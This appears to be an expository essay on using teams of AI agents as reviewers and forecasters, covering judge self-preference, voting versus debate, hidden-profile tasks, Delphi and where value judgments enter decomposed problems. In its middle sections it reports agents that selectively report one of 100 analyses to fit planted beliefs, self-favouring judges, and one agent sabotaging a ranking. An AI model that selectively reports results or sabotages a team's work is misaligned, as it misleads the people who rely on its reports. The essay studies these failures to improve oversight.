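In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models showed this bias, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Revealing the names made the bias slightly smaller, so hiding them does not prevent it.

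Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for models' apparent preference for their own answers. A model that gets a hard question wrong is also likely to judge the answers poorly, so it may vote for its own wrong answer by mistake rather than out of bias. To test this, they checked how often the same judge voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question. When they repeated four earlier studies, the difficulty of judging hard questions accounted for about 90 percent of the apparent self-preference.

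Uncertainty could explain some of the results of Ansari and colleagues. A judge that ranks answers at random places each one in the middle on average, which is too high for weak answers, and the two Qwen models' answers were the weakest. But uncertainty can't explain the largest bias, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other judges ranked Sol's answers about 4.7 out of 8 on average, already near the middle, while Sol ranked them about 1.7. Sol may still have been applying its own standards consistently, and no doctors have yet checked whose ranking was better.

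*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sums up the wider research as showing a real but small effect that varies between models and comes largely from style. This is still a problem for a red team, because a reviewer that shares the author's idea of good analysis can be too easy on the work even if it doesn't recognise the work as its own.

### Reading an analysis or redoing it

A red team that builds a rival analysis can find things that a careful reader won't. *VADE* (2026) describes a direct comparison of two arrangements that used the same model and budget. In one, an AI inspector received an analysis and its evidence and looked for defects, and another inspector then checked again. In the other, an agent received only the evidence and worked out its own answer.

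The inspectors found most of the missing evidence and numerical errors. But they missed 16 of the 28 cases where the analysis was consistent and the evidence also supported a different reasonable answer, and 7 of the 12 conclusions that went further than the evidence allowed. In the border example, an inspector might confirm every step of the argument for an exercise without noticing that the same facts fit a bluff.

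The comparison covers only defects that the independent analysis found, so it can't show which defects the inspectors might have caught that the analysis missed. It still gives a good reason to withhold the conclusion, as well as the author's reasoning, from at least one reviewer.

### Building the conditions into software

Giving an AI reviewer a separate context and access to sources is easy, but agents don't always use the sources. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code access to an online archive of papers, and it never fetched the papers that an article cited. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 46.7 percent of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7 percent. In machine learning, reading the cited papers made no difference, perhaps because the models were already familiar with the literature. An agency's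 own secret reports would be new to any model, so a reviewer of intelligence analysis should have to read them.

Builders can also choose reviewers with different training. *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a system for climate research, used one Claude and one GPT reviewer, on the grounds that two copies of one model have "zero epistemic independence". That claim is too strong, because two fresh Claude reviews in Song's experiment shared only about 52 percent of their matched errors, compared with 46 percent for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review.

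A program can force an author to respond to criticism. In CMIP-Forge, the agent must keep revising its work until the reviewers approve it. Most human red teams can't demand that much, but the requirement is dangerous if the reviewers are often wrong, because the agent may give up a correct conclusion to satisfy them. It would be safer to require the agent to answer each objection with evidence. The person who receives the final paper still has to be willing to change course.

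None of this prevents a sponsor from choosing a team for its conclusion, as the organisers of Team B did. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show how easy it is to do the same with AI agents. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched the beliefs they had been given. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

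An AI reviewer from another company passed 86 percent of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40, most of the human experts on the panel passed the report in 31 cases. Each reported analysis was defensible on its own, but the reviewers couldn't see the other analyses that the agent had tried and left out.

Miao and colleagues propose that agents run and record many reasonable analyses, then check how unusual the reported result is among them. When they applied this to the human immigration studies, 13.5 percent of the reported results fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the range. This check would be harder to apply to an intelligence estimate, which is rarely a single statistical result. But a sponsor could at least run the same red team several times with different starting beliefs and keep every report.

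## Is discussion among agents better than asking each one separately?

A sponsor who runs the same red team several times has to turn several reports into one judgment. The simplest way is to have each agent answer alone, then take a vote or an average. The agents can also read one another's answers and argue before settling on one. When all the agents have the same information, voting has usually done about as well as discussion with much less computation. Discussion can help more when one agent can show the others a proof, or when agents know different things, though the agents tested so far have often failed to share what they knew.

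### Why separate answers help

Suppose five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three or exactly four agents can be right. Voting raises accuracy from 70 to 83.7 percent, even though no agent has learned anything, because the others usually outvote an agent that answers wrongly.

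The gain depends on independence. If half the time all five agents share a single draw, so that they are right together or wrong together, the majority is right only 76.8 percent of the time. If they always share one draw, the figure stays at 70 percent and four of the five agents are wasted. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, expresses the loss as an effective number of agents, based on how much the average of their answers fluctuates:

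effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

If agents share a draw half the time, the correlation between them is 0.5. Five such agents provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as just under two.

Copies of one model share errors because they are the same system reading the same prompt. Their answers differ only because the software picks each word partly at random. As a result, one copy may make a slip, such as dropping a digit, that another avoids. But a misconception from the training data is likely to turn up in every copy, and a vote can't remove it.

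Voting can lower accuracy. If each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five independent agents is right 32 percent of the time. Mixing models reduces shared errors but doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote. In a small trial, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama model with a Qwen model. The correlation between their errors fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

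### Separating the vote from the exchange

Most experiments on debate follow the same steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. A program shows each agent the question again, along with its own answer and the other agents' answers and reasons, and asks for an updated answer.
3. All the agents revise at once. The program may repeat this exchange for several rounds.
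4. The program takes a majority vote on the final answers.

Researchers can take a vote using only the answers from step 1, then take another after the exchange. The difference between the two results is what the exchange contributed.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this separation using five copies of a small model on seven tests. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent correct:

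| Test | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| School mathematics problems | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Everyday knowledge | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Average of all seven | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

Debate's low average comes from the two mathematics tests. On the other five, two rounds of debate matched the vote or beat it by up to 2.7 points. But with a Llama model, the vote did better on five of the seven tests. Averaged over both models, one agent scored 67.0 percent, the vote scored 74.7 and two rounds of debate scored 71.5. Someone who compared debate only with a single agent would see a gain of 4.5 points and might not notice that voting alone gained 7.6.

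The arithmetic results suggest that copies answering separately make different mistakes, so a vote cancels nearly all of them. Once the copies have read one another's answers, they start to agree, and a vote among agents that agree is hardly better than one agent's answer. In medicine, the copies probably had the same gaps in knowledge, so voting corrected few mistakes and debate did little harm.

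Choi and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model, debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. It is as if each agent had an urn of ten balls, seven marked with the right answer and three with a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, then adds one matching ball for each of the group's five answers, including its own. If four answers were right, its urn now has 11 right balls out of 15, or 73 percent. If two were right, it has 9 out of 15, or 60 percent. Each answer is right 70 percent of the time, so on average 3.5 of the five new balls are right and the expected share stays at 70 percent. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

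The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons. So the proof shows what happens if arguments have no influence, and only experiments can show whether they have any. In these experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. It should have risen if right answers had come with noticeably better arguments.

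Choi and colleagues then tried to steer debate towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, average accuracy rose above 82 percent. Since no answer key is available in practice, they also tested versions in which agents kept an answer that matched the previous majority, or sometimes adopted the majority's answer. These versions reached about 76 percent, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than voting without debate.

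### Agents that give up right answers

Average accuracy can stay flat even when many agents switch from wrong answers to right ones and from right to wrong. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30 percent chance of becoming right, and a right agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming wrong. A team that starts at 70 percent accuracy rises to 72 percent after one round, while a team that starts at 90 percent falls to 84, so the same debate can help a weak team and harm a strong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if these chances stay constant, both teams drift towards 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent.

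Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (*Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, 2025) looked for this harm in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, the weakest of the three models. They ran ten combinations of agents on three tests and compared the accuracy of each group's vote before debate and after two rounds. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on everyday knowledge, but raised it in six of the ten on school mathematics.

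The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where debate lowered the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals from 40 to 28 percent. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals scored 65.8 percent by voting and 58.8 percent by debating, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree rather than challenge mistakes.

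Debate lowered scores even when strong agents outnumbered weak ones. Two Llamas and a Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on the three tests, although Llama is clearly the better model. Two GPT-4o-minis and a Mistral lost only 0.4 to 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The instructions may have contributed to the losses by telling agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice". But the experiments with contrarian instructions showed that telling agents to resist one another doesn't reliably fix the problem.

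Arguments sometimes change answers for the right reasons. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had agents work out each character's role in puzzles where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. If an agent proposes that Rachel and Violet are both knights, any other agent can check that Olivia must then be lying.

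The agents debated one character at a time, revised their answers after each, and finally voted. Success depended mostly on how well the models could reason and how different they were. The order of discussion and whether agents saw confidence scores made little difference. Pressure from a majority discouraged agents from correcting mistakes, but effective teams overturned wrong majorities. Sound reasoning was the best predictor of improvement. These results are evidence against the urn model's assumption, at least on puzzles where one agent can check another's logic.

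### What the same budget would buy

Voting on the first answers costs less than the debate that follows them, so a builder could spend the difference on more answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many separate answers use as many tokens as a debate in which each agent reads only the others' latest answers:

separate answers = N × R + (R − 1) × N × (N − 1) × r

Here N is the number of agents, R is the number of rounds including the initial answers, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. With a 200-token question and 500-token answers, r is 500/700. Five agents over three rounds use about as many tokens as 44 separate answers, mostly because the agents read one another's answers.

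*PACE* applies this kind of accounting to nine published studies. Teams of communicating agents scored 4.2 points lower on average than a vote over repeated answers or a single system with a matched budget, and they failed to beat these alternatives in 74 percent of comparisons. Teams beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their lead to a vote over the single model's repeated answers. The gap was only 1.2 points in the two studies that fixed a shared budget or limit, so the fairest comparisons are closer to a tie than to a defeat. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so the average may not represent the whole field.

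*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), by Wunderlich and colleagues, was the only study with a positive average. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reading of its charts, agent teams led by 2.0 points when using comparable amounts of computation. This figure comes from two configurations, and computation wasn't matched question by question. The result is a reason to keep testing, but it doesn't outweigh the other studies.

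*Think More or Read More?* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for separate answers. If an agent can process 4,000 tokens, reading four 500-token answers leaves 2,000 tokens for its own reasoning. Separate answers followed by a vote must therefore do at least as well as discussion, provided that more reasoning never hurts and that the other answers contain nothing that raises the limit of what the agent can work out. A defender of debate should object to the second condition, because another agent's answer might contain an idea that the agent would never reach on its own, however long it reasoned.

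*The Cost of Consensus* compares debate with another low-compute alternative, in which each agent revises its own answer without seeing anyone else's. Copies of one model did better this way than in an unguided debate, so some of the apparent benefit of discussion may just come from making a second attempt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one small model to compare four ways of organising agents, including two kinds of debate. More complex arrangements did not consistently improve reasoning.

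Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment, using copies of Llama 3.1-8B on 250 hard multiple-choice questions. Five copies debating for three rounds got 56.7 percent right and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1 percent right with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy could easily be chance. But the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five separate answers. Anyone who takes unanimity as a sign of certainty would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

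### Teams with one strong member

Copies of a model are equally able, so their votes deserve equal weight. In a mixed team, weak members can outvote a strong one, and discussion might help by letting them recognise the better answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with teams of four models of varying strength. The agents discussed each question for four rounds without assigned roles and then voted. There were 100 questions per test, and the figures are percentages correct:

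| Test | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best model alone | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

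Discussion beat voting on all five tests, unlike in most of the experiments with copies. But the best model alone did slightly better than discussion on four tests and much better on the fifth. A builder who knows which model is strongest should probably use it alone.

Pappu and colleagues report losses of up to 41.1 percent, which sounds worse than the table because they measure against its last column. That column gives the score of a team that always picked a member with the right answer whenever there was one. No real team could do this reliably, and some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

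A second set of experiments shows more clearly how a team wastes expertise. Agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent received NASA's reasoning about each item. Even when the others knew which agent was the expert, the team's ranking had 82 percent more error than the expert's. In one exchange, some agents wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent responded by proposing eighth place as a compromise.

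Compromises like this were associated with worse results, and larger teams lost more of the expert's advantage. According to research that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams match their expert once they know who that is. The agents in these exercises were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may be better at deferring to an expert. Compromising did help when one agent tried to sabotage the ranking, because it limited the damage.

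### When each agent holds different facts

The strongest case for discussion is that it lets agents combine facts, which a vote can't do. If one agent has read the imagery reports about Country A's border and another has read the speeches, neither may know enough to suspect an invasion. Counting their answers won't help unless they first tell each other what they know.

Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. As in the earlier hiring example, every member knows the facts that favour a wrong option, while the facts that favour the right one are divided among them. People are bad at pooling these private facts. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The hidden-profile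 groups spent much more of the discussion on facts that everyone already knew than on private ones.

AI agents have the same trouble. Li, Naito and Shirado built a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models, and accuracy was 30.1 percent when the information was split among the agents and 80.7 percent when it was complete. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version of the task shows why discussion fails. Five copies of Llama 3.1-8B chose among four candidates. Each copy saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate but only two of the six that favoured the right one.

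| Arrangement | Right candidate chosen |
|---|---|
| Vote of five agents without discussion | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 separate answers | 1.0% |
| Discussion for three rounds | 18.2% |
| "Discussion" using messages from unrelated puzzles | 24.8% |
| Random guess | 25% |
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |

More votes made the result worse because most individual answers were wrong. Discussion beat voting, as the theory predicts, but did worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned both of its private facts in only 6 percent of the puzzles. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the same wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind only 4 percent of the time after real discussion, but 63 percent of the time when the messages came from unrelated puzzles. This is a small model, and stronger ones should share facts more reliably.

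Agents may pool facts better if they know who has them. Pappu and colleagues ran a hidden-profile task in which each agent had private information about one candidate in a student election. The team's error was 66 percent higher than the expert benchmark's when the agents weren't told who knew what, and 17 percent higher when they were. Each figure has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

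Still, the last row of the table points to a simpler solution, which is to put all the documents into one agent's context if they fit. When the material is too long, or security rules keep some of it apart, each agent could list all its facts before any agent names a favourite.

Discussion also has an advantage when one agent can prove its point. Suppose four agents say 8,051 is prime and the fifth says it equals 83 × 97. A vote gives the wrong answer, but anyone who does the multiplication can see that the fifth agent is right. Few intelligence questions allow a proof like this, but an agent can quote the page of an intercepted message that its conclusion depends on, and the others can look it up.

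### Discussion at a distance

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to spread information while limiting the pressure to agree. Experts write their estimates separately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind the most extreme ones, and the experts revise their estimates. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the median (the middle estimate) as the group's answer.

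Suppose five analysts put the chance of an invasion at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60 percent. The median is 15. The coordinator circulates the reason behind the 60, which is that field hospitals near the border have stocks of blood. The analysts revise to 10, 15, 25, 30 and 60, and the median rises to 25. If the coordinator had only taken a vote or averaged the first answers, the others would not have learned about the blood, and in a meeting the analyst who answered 60 might not have dared to mention it.

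Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999. Twelve studies found Delphi more accurate than combining the first answers, two found it less accurate and two found no difference. Compared with ordinary group discussion, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and no different in two. One explanation is that better-informed people tend to keep their estimates while less-informed people move towards the group.

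An AI debate already resembles Delphi, since the agents answer alone, read the other answers and revise. But copies of one model are equally well informed unless they have different documents, so the agents that keep their answers may be no more likely to be right than those that change them. The summary of the group's answers could also do harm, because *Not Just RLHF* found that a model is much more likely to accept a wrong argument when its peers agree. A Delphi procedure for agents should perhaps pass on the reasons and leave out the numbers.

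### Teams of forecasters

Real forecasts combine many of these difficulties, because the facts are scattered and nobody can prove an answer in advance. Working together can make people's forecasts more accurate. In a large US forecasting tournament that Barbara Mellers and colleagues described in 2014, volunteers randomly assigned to online teams forecast more accurately than those who worked alone. Team members could look for different information and share it.

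The best results from AI forecasters have come from combining separate forecasts, much as averaging improved human analysts' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar convergence between AI models and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

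Four of the ten professionals on the Metaculus leaderboard ranked ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the team of ten bots did. A large team can cancel out random errors, but it also includes many weak forecasters. Builders can exclude them only if someone has scored their earlier forecasts.

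## Where do value judgments go when a problem is split?

Unlike voting and discussion, which give every agent the whole question, decomposition gives each agent only a piece. It suits factual estimates whose parts someone can check. If the answer also depends on what matters and how much, the value judgments end up in places where nobody has to defend them, such as a cut-off for reporting, a word like "unlikely", or the rule that combines the parts.

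### What splitting does well

From about 2018, the research organisation Ought studied this idea under the name factored cognition. It asked whether people could solve a hard problem together if each worked briefly on one small piece without seeing the rest. If they could, a machine might answer difficult questions through steps simple enough for a person to check.

Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, describe a current system of this kind. One agent takes a claim, such as that buying Nvidia shares is the best strategy for the next year, and divides it into a tree of narrower claims, for instance that companies are spending more on AI. Other agents research the claims at the ends of the branches and score each from 0 to 1. Another agent then works back towards the original claim, combining scores with weights that it picks itself:

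score of a claim = constant + (weight × score of each part, added up)

The researchers tried this on 736 questions about financial and prediction markets, using three kinds of research agent. A random choice would have been right 48 percent of the time.

| Research agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with splitting | Cost alone | Cost with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic web search | 53.9% | 65.6% | $0.02 | $0.26 |
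| Agent that writes and runs its own data analysis | 62.0% | 70.1% | $0.07 | $1.36 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 63.0% | 71.1% | $4.02 | $14.10 |

The average gain is about nine percentage points, which Cheng and colleagues report as 15.84 percent because they measure it relative to the starting accuracy. More computing doesn't explain the whole gain. Splitting with basic web search beat Deep Research alone and cost much less. It also beat a method that combines several lines of reasoning about the undivided question, which scored 60.7 percent and cost 55 cents. The main results don't compare splitting with a plain vote over a dozen web-search answers, which would have cost about as much.

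Splitting a problem helps partly because independent errors cancel, as they do in a vote. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system works best when the parts are independent but can't guarantee that they are.

The answer key for these questions gave each option a value in dollars, such as the return on a dollar invested, and the right answer was the option that paid most. That is a reasonable way to score a forecast, but an investor who would lose her house if the shares fell might sensibly prefer a safer option.

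A weight also means something different when the claim is about what someone should do. A weight on rising AI spending expresses how strongly one fact supports another, and evidence can show that it is wrong. If the claim is that Country B's allies should evacuate their embassies, a weight on staff safety expresses how much safety matters, which research cannot correct. The formula treats both kinds of weight the same way. Because the agent that picks the weights sees only one claim and the parts directly below it, safety could count heavily in one branch and hardly at all in another.

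### Five places where values enter

Someone first has to choose the question. "Will Country A invade within 30 days?" leaves out a missile strike on the capital, which could kill embassy staff without an invasion. Someone then chooses the options and decides how much each criterion counts. The table shows invented scores out of 10 for three options.

| Option | Staff safety | Avoiding panic | Total if safety counts for 60% | Total if safety counts for 50% |
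|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate everyone | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Stay | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Send families home | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

If the coordinator lists only the first two options, the answer depends on the weights. The third option wins with either set, so leaving it out would matter more than any argument about the weights. Splitting a criterion also changes the result, much as splitting a row of evidence does in Heuer's matrix. If one agent proposes "safety of diplomats" and another "safety of their families", safety gets two thirds of the weight when all criteria count equally.

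The remaining two places are the amount of evidence required before anyone acts or raises an alarm, and the final trade-off.

In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, Jansen and Pehlke (2025) let agents do most of this work. Agents representing different stakeholders propose options and criteria, set the weights and score the options. The researchers tested the system on 102 investment proposals to an online organisation whose members vote on how to spend its funds. They treated the members' votes as correct. They counted a wrong approval as ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, because a wrong approval wastes money while a wrong rejection only misses an opportunity.

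| | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-20b, a small open model | 27 | 0 | 270 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 46 | 76 | 49 |
| Rejecting every proposal | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

When a wrong approval counts ten times as much as a wrong rejection, GPT-5 has the lowest weighted error of the seven models and OSS-20b has the highest. The two swap places at equal weights, and the switch happens when a wrong approval counts about 1.9 times as much as a wrong rejection. At 10 to 1, a program that rejected everything would have beaten all seven models, which suggests that the ratio is too harsh for comparing them. But Jansen and Pehlke published the ratio, so anyone who disagrees with it can recalculate the results with a different one.

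### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose that failing to evacuate before an invasion would be 19 times as bad as evacuating for nothing. Call the cost of a needless evacuation 1, and the probability of an invasion p. Staying then has an expected cost of 19p, and leaving has an expected cost of 1 − p. Leaving is better when

19p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/20, or 0.05

Suppose an agent puts the probability of an invasion at 0.2 and reports that one is "unlikely", which is true in ordinary English. At 0.2, staying has an expected loss of 3.8 and leaving has one of 0.8, so a coordinator that reads "unlikely" and drops the matter has chosen the option with nearly five times the expected loss. If a miss were only three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.25 and dropping the matter would be right. The agent has therefore settled how bad a miss is through its choice of word,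 although nobody asked it to and the coordinator can't tell from the word that it has.

Rudner (1953) made the general argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

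Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that researchers take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with the pollutant dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists later re-examined the slides twice and came up with different counts. The seven members of the last group, in 1990, often disagreed and decided by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and may expose the public to more of it, while calling every one a cancer may impose needless costs on industry.

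Regulators then had to interpret the counts. Some assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, and others assumed that lower doses reduce the risk but never eliminate it. The study couldn't settle this because 50 female rats at each dose were too few to detect one extra case of cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

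Douglas thinks scientists should use values only to decide which error to risk when the evidence is uncertain enough that either error is possible. A scientist who wants dioxin to be safe should not treat that wish as evidence that it is.

### Small risks that nobody reports

Suppose the allies decide to move their staff out by road. A coordinator divides the journey into eight stages, gives each to an agent, and asks for a report on any stage with at least a 5 percent chance of a fatal attack. Each agent finds a risk of 4 percent and reports nothing. If the risks are independent, the chance of a fatal attack somewhere on the journey is

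1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 0.28

No agent has made a mistake. Five percent may have been a sensible limit for the whole journey, but the coordinator applied it to each stage. To keep the total at 5 percent, each stage would need a limit of about 0.64 percent, and the agents would then report many dangers that hardly matter.

The 28 percent figure also depends on how the risks are related. If one militia controls the whole road and will attack either on every stage or on none, the total risk is only 4 percent. An agent that studies a single stage can't know which case applies. The coordinator could find out, but would need more information than eight empty reports provide.

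Even with all eight numbers, the coordinator could combine them badly. A weighted average of eight risks of 4 percent is 4 percent. Cheng and colleagues also tested a rule that combines claims with AND, OR and NOT, and its OR would give the correct 28 percent. On their market questions, however, the logical rule gained less than three points on average, while the weighted sum gained nine. A rule that performs well on typical forecasts can therefore be the wrong one for combining risks.

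### Majorities that contradict themselves

Now suppose three agents consider the whole evacuation. They agree that the staff should leave if the threat is serious and the road is safe enough, and should stay otherwise.

| | Is the threat serious? | Is the road safe enough? | Should the staff leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
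| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where one majority of judges may find that a contract was valid and a different majority that the defendant's conduct broke such a contract, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

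In a worse case, also from their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the purchase only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the purchase even though every premise wins by two votes to one.

For a team of agents, how the software combines their answers settles the dilemma. The staff leave if the program takes a vote on each premise and derives the answer from the results, but they stay if every agent answers the whole question and the program counts the answers. The designer may have chosen between these arrangements to save money, without noticing that the choice could determine whether the staff evacuate.

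The pattern may not be common. If three agents each judged the two premises by separate coin tosses, it would occur about 9 percent of the time. Copies of one model disagree less often than coin-tossing agents would, so they should produce the pattern less often.

A cleverer voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group answers if it also accepts every consistent combination of individual answers, gives each member an equal say and treats every question in the same way. A group has to give something up:

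- It can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. But members may disagree about which questions are the premises. Someone who is sure the staff should stay may take that as a reason to doubt that the road is safe.
- It can require a larger majority. With three questions, more than two thirds of the members would have to agree. For three agents that means all of them, and the team in the table would decide nothing.
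- It can let one member decide.

Discussion sometimes removes the difficulty. Majority voting gives consistent answers if, after discussion, the members can be ordered, say from most to least worried, so that those who answer yes to any given question are all at one end. With an odd number of members, these are the middle member's answers.

### Values that belong to the whole

In the road example, an agent with all eight reports could have worked out the total risk. Fairness is harder to divide because it often depends on how decisions compare with one another. Suppose a separate agent at each of eight embassies decides who gets a seat on the first flight. Each agent narrowly prefers diplomats to locally hired staff, for reasons defensible in that city. As a result, no locally hired employee gets a seat on any of the eight flights.

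Suppose two drivers in different cities have the same job and face the same danger, but only one gets a seat. Either decision could be reasonable by itself. The unfairness lies in the difference between them, so an agent that studies only one driver's case can't find it.

A designer can sometimes turn fairness into a local rule, for instance by reserving two seats on every flight for local staff. But someone has to consider all the embassies together to choose that number. The rule will also work badly if one embassy has twenty local employees in danger and another has none. An agent that checks the eight decisions for fairness must see all of them and have the authority to change them.

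### Can agents report probabilities and leave the values to others?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) drew a different conclusion from Rudner's premise. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but report how probable each one is. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor wants to give to a child and a vet wants to give to a pet monkey. The evidence that the batch is free of live virus might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. If the laboratory only declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If it gives them both the same probability, each can apply a different threshold.

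This is good advice for teams of agents, and it avoids much of the trouble described above. An official who receives "0.2" instead of "unlikely" can see that it exceeds her threshold of 0.05. Eight reports of 4 percent at least give the coordinator numbers to combine. Averaging probabilities also avoids the contradictory majorities, because an average of coherent sets of probabilities is itself coherent.

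Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, and so still makes a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of that kind either. He admitted that his view faced great, perhaps fatal, difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, but he thought these difficulties couldn't justify the idea that scientists should accept hypotheses.

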